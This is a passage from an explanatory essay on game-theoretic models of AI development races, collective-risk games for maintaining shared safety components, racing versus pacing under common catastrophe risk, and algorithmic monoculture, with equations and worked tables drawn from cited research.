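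It isn't clear that all the models understood the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Assigning a model the most risk-seeking character instead of the most cautious one also raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore better evidence about how particular models respond to particular prompts than about how companies behave.

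Small trials with three, four and five players did not show the steady rise in unsafe play that the race model would suggest. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. But adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt, so these trials cannot isolate the effect of competition.

### How an experiment could test correlation

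Neither experiment tests correlation, because both use private risk and, as in the original model, a surviving player gains nothing from a rival's setback.

A small change to the 60% treatment would be enough to test whether the reach of a disaster affects behaviour. If the prize passed to a surviving rival, always being safe would earn more than always being unsafe, whatever the rival did. If the unsafe player's setback also wiped out a safe rival, unsafe play would become risk-dominant again. The two versions would have the same maximum risk and the same payoffs in each round, so a difference in behaviour would be good evidence that reach matters. The difference might be small, though, because people barely distinguished between risks of 60% and 90%.

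### How far the race model applies

Even when speed only decides who finishes first, the risk of disaster must be high before safety becomes risk-dominant: about 0.45 if disasters are independent, 0.40 if unsafe labs fail together, and 0.67 if the safe lab fails too. If being unsafe gave a lab a 10% chance of ruin, unsafe development would spread in all three cases. In this race, correlation affects the choice only when unsafe development is very likely to ruin the lab. An outage or a leaked dataset would hardly matter unless it made the lab lose the prize.

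If only five labs existed and they raced in pairs, the original upper threshold would be 0.85 instead of 0.78, because a lone unsafe lab would meet only safe rivals, while each safe lab would meet the unsafe one in a quarter of its races. The imitation rule also compares average payoffs, as though each lab had seen how a strategy performs over many races. Real labs may see only one race for a given prize, and they might imitate a careless winner that was just lucky.

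A lab that looked ahead and expected its rival to fail could hold back and prepare to take over. Models of forward-looking firms treat such plans directly. A loss that strikes everyone when the labs together invest too little also needs a different model, because one unsafe lab is enough to cause a disaster in the race models described here.

The choice between safe and unsafe is also too crude for many decisions about shared components. A lab might skip one test and keep the others, gaining a little speed and adding a little risk. It might also develop its own models carefully but neglect a library that its rivals use. In the race model, a safe lab has no disasters of its own and cannot make its rival safer, so the model can show when a lab would give up speed to protect itself, but not when it would fix a shared component for everyone.

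## Collective-risk games: when a common loss sustains investment

In the AI race model, one careless lab is enough to cause a disaster. Many shared components, however, can survive some neglect if enough of their users look after them. The collective-risk game models this situation.

Each of N players starts with the same wealth and decides whether to give up a share c of it for protection. If at least M of them contribute, nobody loses anything more. If fewer do, a disaster occurs with probability r, and everyone, including those who contributed, loses all their remaining wealth.

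The players' losses are perfectly correlated because the whole group faces a single disaster. But this correlation doesn't affect each player's expected payoff, just as it doesn't affect a lab's expected loss pL. A player has a reason to contribute because its own contribution may determine whether its risk is r or zero.

### The deciding contributor

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, put this game into a large population that imitates success. Chance sorts the players into groups of N, and x is the share of the population that contributes. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute, which has probability

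Γ(x) = C(N − 1, M − 1) × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(N−M),

where C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 players from N − 1. The replicator equation is then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[rΓ(x) − c],

if we count everything in units of a player's starting wealth. Contributors and free-riders do equally well when r times the chance of being the deciding contributor equals c.

Suppose groups have five members, three must contribute, and a contribution costs a tenth of a player's wealth. Then Γ(x) = 6x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 0.375 when half the population contributes. Players can therefore gain by contributing only if r exceeds 0.1/0.375, or about 0.267. Below that, contributions die out whatever the starting mixture of contributors and free-riders.

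At r = 0.8, the two sides balance at x = 17.5% and x = 82.5%. The lower point is unstable. A population that starts below it loses all its contributors, because a contributor is too likely to be alone or joined by only one other. A population that starts above it moves to 82.5% and stays there.

The remaining 17.5% keep free-riding. If nearly everyone contributed, a group would almost always have more contributors than it needed, so a player could stop contributing at almost no risk. At the stable point, free-riders and contributors earn the same, and about 4% of groups still have too few contributors.

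The lower point, the tipping point, depends heavily on how the payoffs treat contributions when a disaster occurs. Santos and Pacheco's formula subtracts the full contribution even if a disaster then takes everything. If the disaster took only what contributors had left, part of their contribution would be money they would have lost anyway. The tipping point would then fall from 17.5% to about 7%, while the stable point would hardly move.

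### How many must contribute

The next table varies M, again for groups of five, with c = 0.1 and r = 0.8. The first and last rows correspond to Varian's best-shot and weakest-link cases.

| Contributors needed | Lowest r that can sustain contributions | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Groups that succeed at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | none | 41% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 3% | 63% | 94% |
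| 3 | 0.27 | 17% | 83% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 37% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 59% | 100% | 100% |

Santos and Pacheco found that a stricter requirement makes cooperation harder to start but more complete once it starts. When all five members of a group must contribute, none can free-ride without endangering itself, but cooperation will collapse if only half the population contributes.

Smaller groups also do better. In a group of 101 that needs 51 contributors, the chance that one member's contribution decides the outcome is at most 8%. With c = 0.1, that is too low to sustain contributions, even when the loss is certain if the group falls short. Santos and Pacheco concluded that climate agreements among small groups may work better than world summits.

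### One group or many

The evolutionary result depends on having many groups. Players in groups with several contributors tend to keep their wealth, and others copy them. Santos and Pacheco assume that groups are small compared with the population, but the leading labs may all depend on the same library and so form a single group.

Within a single group, a free-rider always earns exactly c more than a contributor, because the disaster hits both or neither. Labs that copied whoever earned more would therefore all stop contributing, however large r was. Even when ten labs are repeatedly split at random into two groups of five, imitation increases the number of contributors only if four, five or six labs already contribute. With three or fewer contributors, contributing dies out.

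Labs that calculate their best choice can do better than labs that imitate others. In a single group of five that needs three contributors, exactly three labs contributing is a Nash equilibrium, because each of them spends 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of more than 0.7. But ten different sets of three are possible, and every lab would rather be one of the two that don't contribute. Another equilibrium is for no lab to contribute.

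Chance can also help sustain contributions. Santos and Pacheco simulated a population of 50 playing in groups of six that needed three contributors, with occasional mistakes and random changes of strategy. At high risk, contributors were in the majority most of the time, regardless of how many there were at the start, because random changes could move the population past the tipping point. With five labs, chance could just as easily remove a contributor the group needed.

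### What people did

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game as an experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each person in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120. Each person could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group fell short, its members lost whatever they had left with probability 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

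When the risk was 90%, only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this treatment. At the lower risks, almost none did.

Each member's fair share of the target was €20, so members of a successful group kept €20 on average. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At the two lower risks, paying nothing was at least as good on average as reaching the target. At 50%, however, a group that paid in and still fell short did worse on average than one that paid nothing or one that reached the target. The failures at 90% are more troubling, because those groups knew the target and the risk, had ten chances to adjust, and stood to lose nearly everything.

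### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's groups knew that €120 would protect them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. Groups of ten bought chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, but in most treatments players knew only a range, with every value in it equally likely.

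Suppose the range runs from 140 to 160 and the group has bought enough chips to be inside it. One more chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1/20, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer but costs €1, so nobody wants to buy it, even though it is worth €8 to the group. If the range is only ten chips wide, the same chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer. The players face a coordination game if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips, and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

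| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | depends on whether it is decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the three wider treatments, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, which was 7%. The pledges weren't binding, and players kept them much more often when doing so was in their own interest.

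Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter much less. In the same researchers' *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups still avoided the threshold when they were unsure how large the loss would be.

A more recent experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five and gave each group ten rounds to contribute up to 200 tokens in total. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, uncertainty spanning 50 to 150 did not significantly reduce contributions. The groups gave roughly the collective optimum of 119 tokens, while self-interested players would have been expected to give about 66. When the threshold averaged 150, uncertainty did lower contributions. Small groups that can communicate may therefore tolerate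 an uncertain threshold as long as the target isn't too demanding.

Hurlstone and colleagues also warned some groups halfway through that the threshold lay in a higher and narrower range than they had thought. Those groups contributed more in the second half, but their total contributions were not statistically higher than those of groups that had faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start. The increase after the warning roughly made up for their lower contributions before it.

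These players knew the probability distribution for the threshold, as participants did in most earlier experiments, according to *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015). Labs have no such distribution for how much testing a shared component needs. Hurlstone and colleagues report that uncertainty reduces cooperation when the distribution is unknown as well.

### When risk and cost respond to behaviour

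The models so far hold r fixed, but years of neglect can make a component more dangerous, and careful maintenance can make it safer. In Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, the risk changes according to

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x],

where u is how strongly free-riders raise the risk compared with how strongly contributors lower it. The state in which nobody contributes and the risk is at its maximum is always stable. A second stable state, with contributors and free-riders at an intermediate risk, can exist only if u exceeds (M − 1)/(N − M).

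In the example with five players and three contributors needed, that limit is 1. At u = 2, two thirds of players contribute in the stable mixture, and the risk settles at 0.34. If u is above about 5.6, the risk stays at its maximum and 85% contribute. At u = 1, contributions and risk can rise and fall in a lasting cycle. If u is below 1, the swings grow until contributions disappear. As contributors bring the risk down, others stop contributing, and by the time the risk has risen again, too few contributors are left for one more to make a difference.

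This is bad for any component that becomes safe quickly after a repair but dangerous only slowly when neglected, because u is then below 1. A lower risk can also lead to more disasters. In the mixture at u = 2, about 21% of groups have too few contributors, and about 7% of all groups suffer a disaster. With r fixed at 0.8, only about 3% suffer one, because the higher risk keeps more players contributing.

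In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) let the cost of contributing change as well, rising when few contribute or when the risk is high. The worst state, with no contributors, maximum risk and maximum cost, is again always stable. Contributors and free-riders can also coexist, at maximum or intermediate risk, but the cost always ends up at its upper or lower limit. Sometimes the model has three stable states at once, and the starting point determines which one a population reaches. Labs that built shared tools for checking a component might therefore settle into routine, cheap maintenance, but from a worse starting point the same labs could find maintenance too expensive to begin.

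*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest model to shared upkeep. Players can free-ride, cooperate, or cooperate and also pay for a separate protective activity. The protection lowers the risk for everyone, including free-riders, but only if at least M players pay for it, where M is two or more.

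When almost nobody contributes, making the protection more effective doesn't help it get started, because a lone contributor gets no benefit whether the protection would remove 10% of the risk or all of it. Once enough players contribute, effective protection can survive even if others free-ride. If labs won't join a shared testing programme because they expect to be alone in it, they need to know that others will join, and designing better tests won't change their minds.

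### Does the game fit AI labs?

The clearest difference from the game is that safety work on a shared component rarely has a known threshold. Some tasks do have one, such as writing a patch, which either closes a hole or doesn't. But each hour of code review lowers the risk a little, and nobody can say when the review is finished.

The next table compares three ways contributions might reduce a shared risk. It shows the share of players who contribute in the long run, again with groups of five and c = 0.1.

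| How contributions reduce the risk | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three contributors remove it | 0% or 71% | 0% or 83% |
| Each removes a fifth of the original risk | 0% | 100% |
| Each halves whatever risk remains | 32% | 59% |

When each contributor removes a fifth of the original risk, the value of contributing doesn't depend on what others do. At r = 0.8, contributing saves the contributor 0.16 and costs 0.1, so everyone contributes from any starting point. At r = 0.4, it saves the contributor only 0.08, so nobody contributes, although each contribution would save the group 0.4. A threshold of three contributors could sustain contributions at that risk. When each contributor halves the remaining risk, some players contribute from any starting point, but the rest free-ride. At r = 0.8, this leaves an average risk of 14%, compared with 2.5% if everyone contributed.

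The numbers in the middle row also apply to a player who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any number of contributors from one to five, since each extra contributor removes a fifth of the expected risk. A lab therefore has the same incentive whether each bit of extra care helps a little or the lab has no idea how much care is enough.

Labs don't know r either, but that may be less of a problem. Expected payoffs depend only on the average value of r, so a lab that thought r was equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 would act as if it were 0.6. That average could be wrong, for example because a shared fault has gone many years without causing a loss. Labs may also disagree about r, and one that puts it below c won't contribute even if it is sure to be the deciding contributor.

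Even a low risk can sustain investment if protection is cheap, because only the ratio of c to r matters. If three of five labs must contribute, and each would spend 0.1% of its wealth to avoid a 5% chance of ruin, the tipping point is at 6% of labs contributing and the stable share is 94%. The AI race model required much higher risks because a cautious lab could lose the prize.

Labs could also create a threshold themselves by each pledging to pay for an audit only if at least two others do. In the example with r = 0.8, the tipping point then disappears, because no lab can lose money by paying when too few others do. The share of labs willing to pledge would grow to 83% even if it started small. But three payments guarantee only that the audit happens. If the labs doubt that one audit is enough to make the component safe, pledging is worth less to them, and with enough doubt they won't do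 it.

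## Races under a common disaster risk

Unlike a one-time payment for an audit, slowing down is a decision a lab has to keep making, and the lab can speed up again at any time in response to its rival. Models of forward-looking firms cover this choice and often assume that a single disaster would end every firm's profits.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each can finish sooner by skimping on safety, and the winner's level of safety determines whether a disaster follows. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger. The paper also found, to its authors' surprise, that the danger rises the more the teams know about each other. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so none can reward or punish another's restraint.

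### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both labs' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either lab exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both labs' profits. The hazard may grow with the more capable lab's distance above the threshold. A lab's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

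Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and r is the rate at which labs discount future profits. Two labs that race together from the threshold see their profits grow at rate α − β but face the hazard. Two labs that pace together, rising with the threshold at speed g, see their profits grow at only g(α − β) but face no risk. As multiples of a lab's current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

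racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard grows with distance, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing one does.

With g = 0.4, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the condition requires a hazard of at least 0.12. Below that, labs cannot pace forever in equilibrium, because either one could race alone, face the same hazard as in a joint race and earn at least as much. At or above 0.12, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing is also one until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 0.30 here, so the labs may still end up racing. The two limits differ because a lab that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still loses customers to its rival's progress. If both slow down, each avoids part of that loss.

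The table uses these values with a discount rate of 0.3, all per year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium | Longest hidden lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Either | 9 months |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.5 | Either | 28 months |
| 0.35 | 2.2 | 4.5 | Pacing | Any |

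In the two middle rows, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, one lab is slightly ahead of the other. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit to the leading lab. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if both then race, but 0.370 if both then pace.

Above 0.30, racing stops being an equilibrium because a lab that got ahead would do better to slow down for a while, even if its rival kept racing. A lab tied with its rival can therefore no longer expect that rival to race forever. If the rival were certain to do so, the tied lab could not make itself safer by slowing down, because the hazard depends only on the more capable lab.

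Pacing also requires that the threshold not be too far behind the labs. At a hazard of 0.20, two tied labs already above the threshold would prefer waiting to racing only if safety would catch up within about 1.3 years. During a longer wait, they would lose too much growth while remaining at risk.

### When rivals cannot see

Labs can use a model internally long before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before a lab's progress becomes visible and affects profits and risk. A lab that breaks an understanding to pace development can then race unseen during the lag. When its rival responds, the rival can match its speed but cannot catch up.

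The last column of the table shows the longest lag at which labs can sustain pacing. At a hazard of 0.15, labs that hid their progress for a year could not sustain pacing, although both would prefer it to racing. Whenever there is a lag, racing together is also a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

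But faster news does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two labs that can each stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends when both have stopped. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit, though possibly a dangerous one. In one example, the labs stop after running a 22% risk of disaster if they split the market evenly regardless of what they do. If market share depends on who is ahead, both can continue until the risk reaches 78%.

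If each lab would learn slowly enough that the other had stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces what a lab loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When a lab is moderately confident that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops, a small improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, while a larger improvement restores it.

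### How much delay a lab will accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster labs go than would be best for them as a group. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research. The share for safety research is always 5%, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. One lab wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

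Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. Labs that chose a common pace would accept the delay as long as V exceeded their monthly discount rate r. A lab that chooses alone ignores the losses that its research may inflict on the other labs, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It also risks losing the prize by slowing down. With N labs, it accepts another month only if V is at least

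Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Labs that chose together would accept another month of delay for a hazard reduction of 0.25%, but a racing lab demands about 8.3%, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5%.

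| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Two forces drive the racing, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, and the share due to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the damage is three times as responsive to every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

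If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when the contest is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%. So the model doesn't show that the contest is always the main problem.

The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore doesn't predict the 18 months. The contest looks important partly because nothing else in the model could produce such a fast race. If takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, or carried a risk below about 12%, no value of κ would make labs put half their computing power into research.

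The 69-month figure also reflects an extreme policy, in which labs almost stop capability research while their computing power doubles every six months. If a common rule could delay takeoff by at most a year, then under the best such rule takeoff would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

### Publishing the findings

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so a lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally and could not improve its own odds of winning the prize. The hazard externality would also disappear. Each lab already bears only a third of the harm from its research, and it would now receive only a third of the benefit of earlier arrival, so it would weigh the two as the group does.

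Gan assumes that research affects a lab only by changing timing and risk. If research also used computing power that the lab could have sold to customers, each lab would prefer its rivals to do it. Free-riding normally harms a group, but here it would probably slow progress even further.

The result holds only for complete and immediate publication. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and secret research brings back the incentive to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, whom publication would help. The result does not apply to every kind of openness. For example, an inspector who verifies how much a lab spends on safety does not give its rivals access to its capability research.

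### Restraint by one lab and the White House Accord

If one of the three labs in Gan's model adopted the common rule's 0.06% alone, its two rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The lab would also gain by abandoning its pledge and speeding up again.

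Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before.

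Audits could still make the race safer. If they led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing faster. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26 to 34% of the benefit. Gan stresses how far these results fall short of a common rule, but a fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement. But the model does not include audits, so it cannot be used to predict whether the accord would lead to any such increase in safety effort.

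### More labs and richer labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects the technology's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

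Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It also lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, but it raises the risk when there are more. A cap on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. The model also predicts that rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small step towards restraint only if the prize is large enough, and otherwise they speed up.

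By contrast, in the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two competitors can be worse than many. Every player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least careful one alone determines the risk to all. Since a more careful player would give up strength without making anyone safer, all players choose the same level of restriction in equilibrium. The most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible in equilibrium. A group of labs in this position would become safer only if the most reckless one changed its mind.

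The pressure towards recklessness in Polborn's model is proportional to

(N − 1)v / [N(N + v)],

where v is what winning is worth to the most reckless player, compared with what a catastrophe would cost it. If v is below 1, the pressure is greatest with two players. If v is between 1 and 5, it is greatest with three. If a catastrophe costs a player hardly more than losing the contest does, v is very large and each new player makes the race more reckless.

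Gan's formula for the contest takes exactly this form if the hazard each lab adds stays fixed as others enter. With his values, v is 3 and the pressure peaks at three labs. Total risk still rises with every lab up to five, because each adds its own hazard. In Polborn's model, a new player adds no risk unless it is less careful than the rest. So whether entry is dangerous depends largely on whether risks add up or come only from the least careful player, as in the weakest-link case of shared security.

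### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes the case for "no" with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. The first to succeed gains W at the other's expense, but with probability q it loses control of the AI, which costs both sides D. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth 0, so a side prefers to pause if

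q > W/(W + D).

If the other side builds, building is better by (1 − q)W, since the catastrophe is equally likely either way. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is low and a coordination game when q is higher. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at q = 10%. One reader objected that someone who expects a friendly superintelligence to save them from dying of old age may value winning far more. If W were as large as D, the threshold would be 50%.

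How bad it is to lose to a rival does not affect the threshold, because a side cannot lose to a rival that has paused. But it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will pause. In the example with a threshold of 10%, pausing becomes risk-dominant only above 18%, and that figure would be higher if losing were worse.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its race, a catastrophe that costs everyone the same deters no one, however large it is, because the cost cancels out of the condition for deploying the technology. Similarly, D drops out of the comparison in the blog post's game when the other side builds. The disagreement is mainly about whether a lab's restraint can prevent the catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe can decide a lab's choice if its rival would also hold back, but is irrelevant if the rival will go ahead regardless.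 A model by RAND, a research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

### What carries over to shared components

These models mostly assume that one disaster ruins everyone, so they don't directly show what happens when failures become more correlated. Gan's payoffs allow a simple comparison, though again only an illustrative one. Suppose a catastrophe ruined only the lab that caused it and the other labs gained nothing from its failure. A racing lab would face the same choice as before, because it already counts only its own loss, and takeoff would still last 18 months. But the takeoff length that is best for the labs as a group would fall from 69 months to 55. In this model, a common disaster makes delay more valuable to the group without giving any single lab a reason to slow down. If a surviving lab could take a ruined rival's share of the prize,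 it would have a reason for care that a common disaster would remove, as in the extension of the imitation-based race model.

A fault in a shared library or testing firm may also cause a disaster at the same rate however fast the labs go. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, this risk does not affect Fudenberg and Koh's comparison between racing and pacing, because it raises the discount rate by the same amount in both. If the hazard grows with distance, the risk favours racing, because labs that may lose everything for an unrelated reason care less about the larger dangers later in a race, just as impatient labs do.

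In these models, no lab can choose to repair a shared component. Safety advances by itself in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and every lab spends the same fixed share on it in Gan's model. But shared upkeep might raise g, the speed at which safety advances, and so slow a race as well as make it safer. If it raised g from 0.4 to 0.7 in the example above, the hazard needed to sustain pacing would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, and racing would stop being an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15 instead of 0.30. At a hazard of 0.20, where labs could have settled on either path, only pacing would remain.

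Whether labs would pay for this work depends on whether they are pacing or racing. Labs that pace can grow only as fast as safety advances, so the increase in g would raise the value of pacing from 4.5 to 6.25 times current yearly profit. Each lab would still prefer the other to pay. Labs that expected to race regardless would gain nothing, because the value of racing doesn't depend on g when the hazard is constant. They would gain something if the hazard grew with distance from the threshold, since faster safety progress would keep them closer to it.

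## Why developers choose the same components

A lab can often build a component itself instead of sharing one, so the correlation between labs' failures is partly a choice. Suppose a shared component fails with probability 2% a year, while one built in-house fails with probability 4%. Each of three labs prefers the shared one. If they each built their own and the components failed independently, all three would fail in the same year with probability 0.04³, or 0.0064%. If they all share, that probability is 2%, about 300 times as high.

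| | Expected failures | At least one lab fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share | 0.06 | 2.0% | 2% |
| Two share, one builds its own | 0.08 | 5.9% | 0.08% |
| One uses the shared component, two build their own | 0.10 | 9.7% | 0.0032% |
| All build their own | 0.12 | 11.5% | 0.0064% |

If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, society should want the labs to share components, because sharing cuts the risk of disaster from 11.5% to 2%. Sharing is also better if the harm from separate failures simply adds up. It becomes a problem when a joint failure does more harm than the same number of separate failures, for example because customers have no other lab to switch to when all three are down.

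Suppose each lab's failure does harm D, and the failure of all three labs does an extra harm E. If E is below about 1.04 times D, society does best when all three share the same component. Above that, one lab should build its own. A second lab should do so only if E exceeds about 26 times D. It is never best for all three to build their own, since one of them could use the safer component without sharing it with anyone. Society therefore gets most of the benefit of diversity when just one lab uses a different component.

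But no lab wants to be that one, because building its own component doubles its risk of failure and the market barely compensates it. Suppose each failed lab loses customers worth M to the survivors. The lab with its own component gains 2M in the 1.92% of years when only its rivals fail and loses M in the 3.92% when only it fails, so its expected gains and losses of customers nearly cancel. With the earlier values of 100 for a lab's own loss and 60 for M, a lab would leave the shared component only if its own component failed less than about 2.7% of the time.

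### A better tool that leaves its users worse off

Sharing can also hurt firms even when no component fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one candidate from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

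The next table gives an example based on the Mallows model, one of the paper's models of ranking errors. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.5%. The cells show each firm's expected gain in thousands of dollars.

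| Gain to A, B | B uses the algorithm | B uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the algorithm** | 123.3, 123.3 | 127.2, 123.0 |
| **A uses its own evaluator** | 123.0, 127.2 | 124.1, 124.1 |

Two firms choosing from the same pool of candidates can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both adopt the same ranking algorithm and earn less than if neither had. The firm that picks second from the shared ranking gets the candidate ranked second. If it used its own evaluator, it would often still get its first choice, because the other firm would have picked someone else.

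Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other is that a firm picking second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The first condition means that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its own human evaluator if the evaluator and the algorithm were equally accurate. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between them. At that point, by the second condition, both firms would still be better off if both used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms adopt it and end up worse off than if both had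 kept their human evaluators.

The loss therefore occurs only when the algorithm's advantage is fairly small. In the example, both firms adopt it and end up worse off if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both gain. The two conditions can also fail for some patterns of error. With some, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and with others a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than an equally accurate one of its own.

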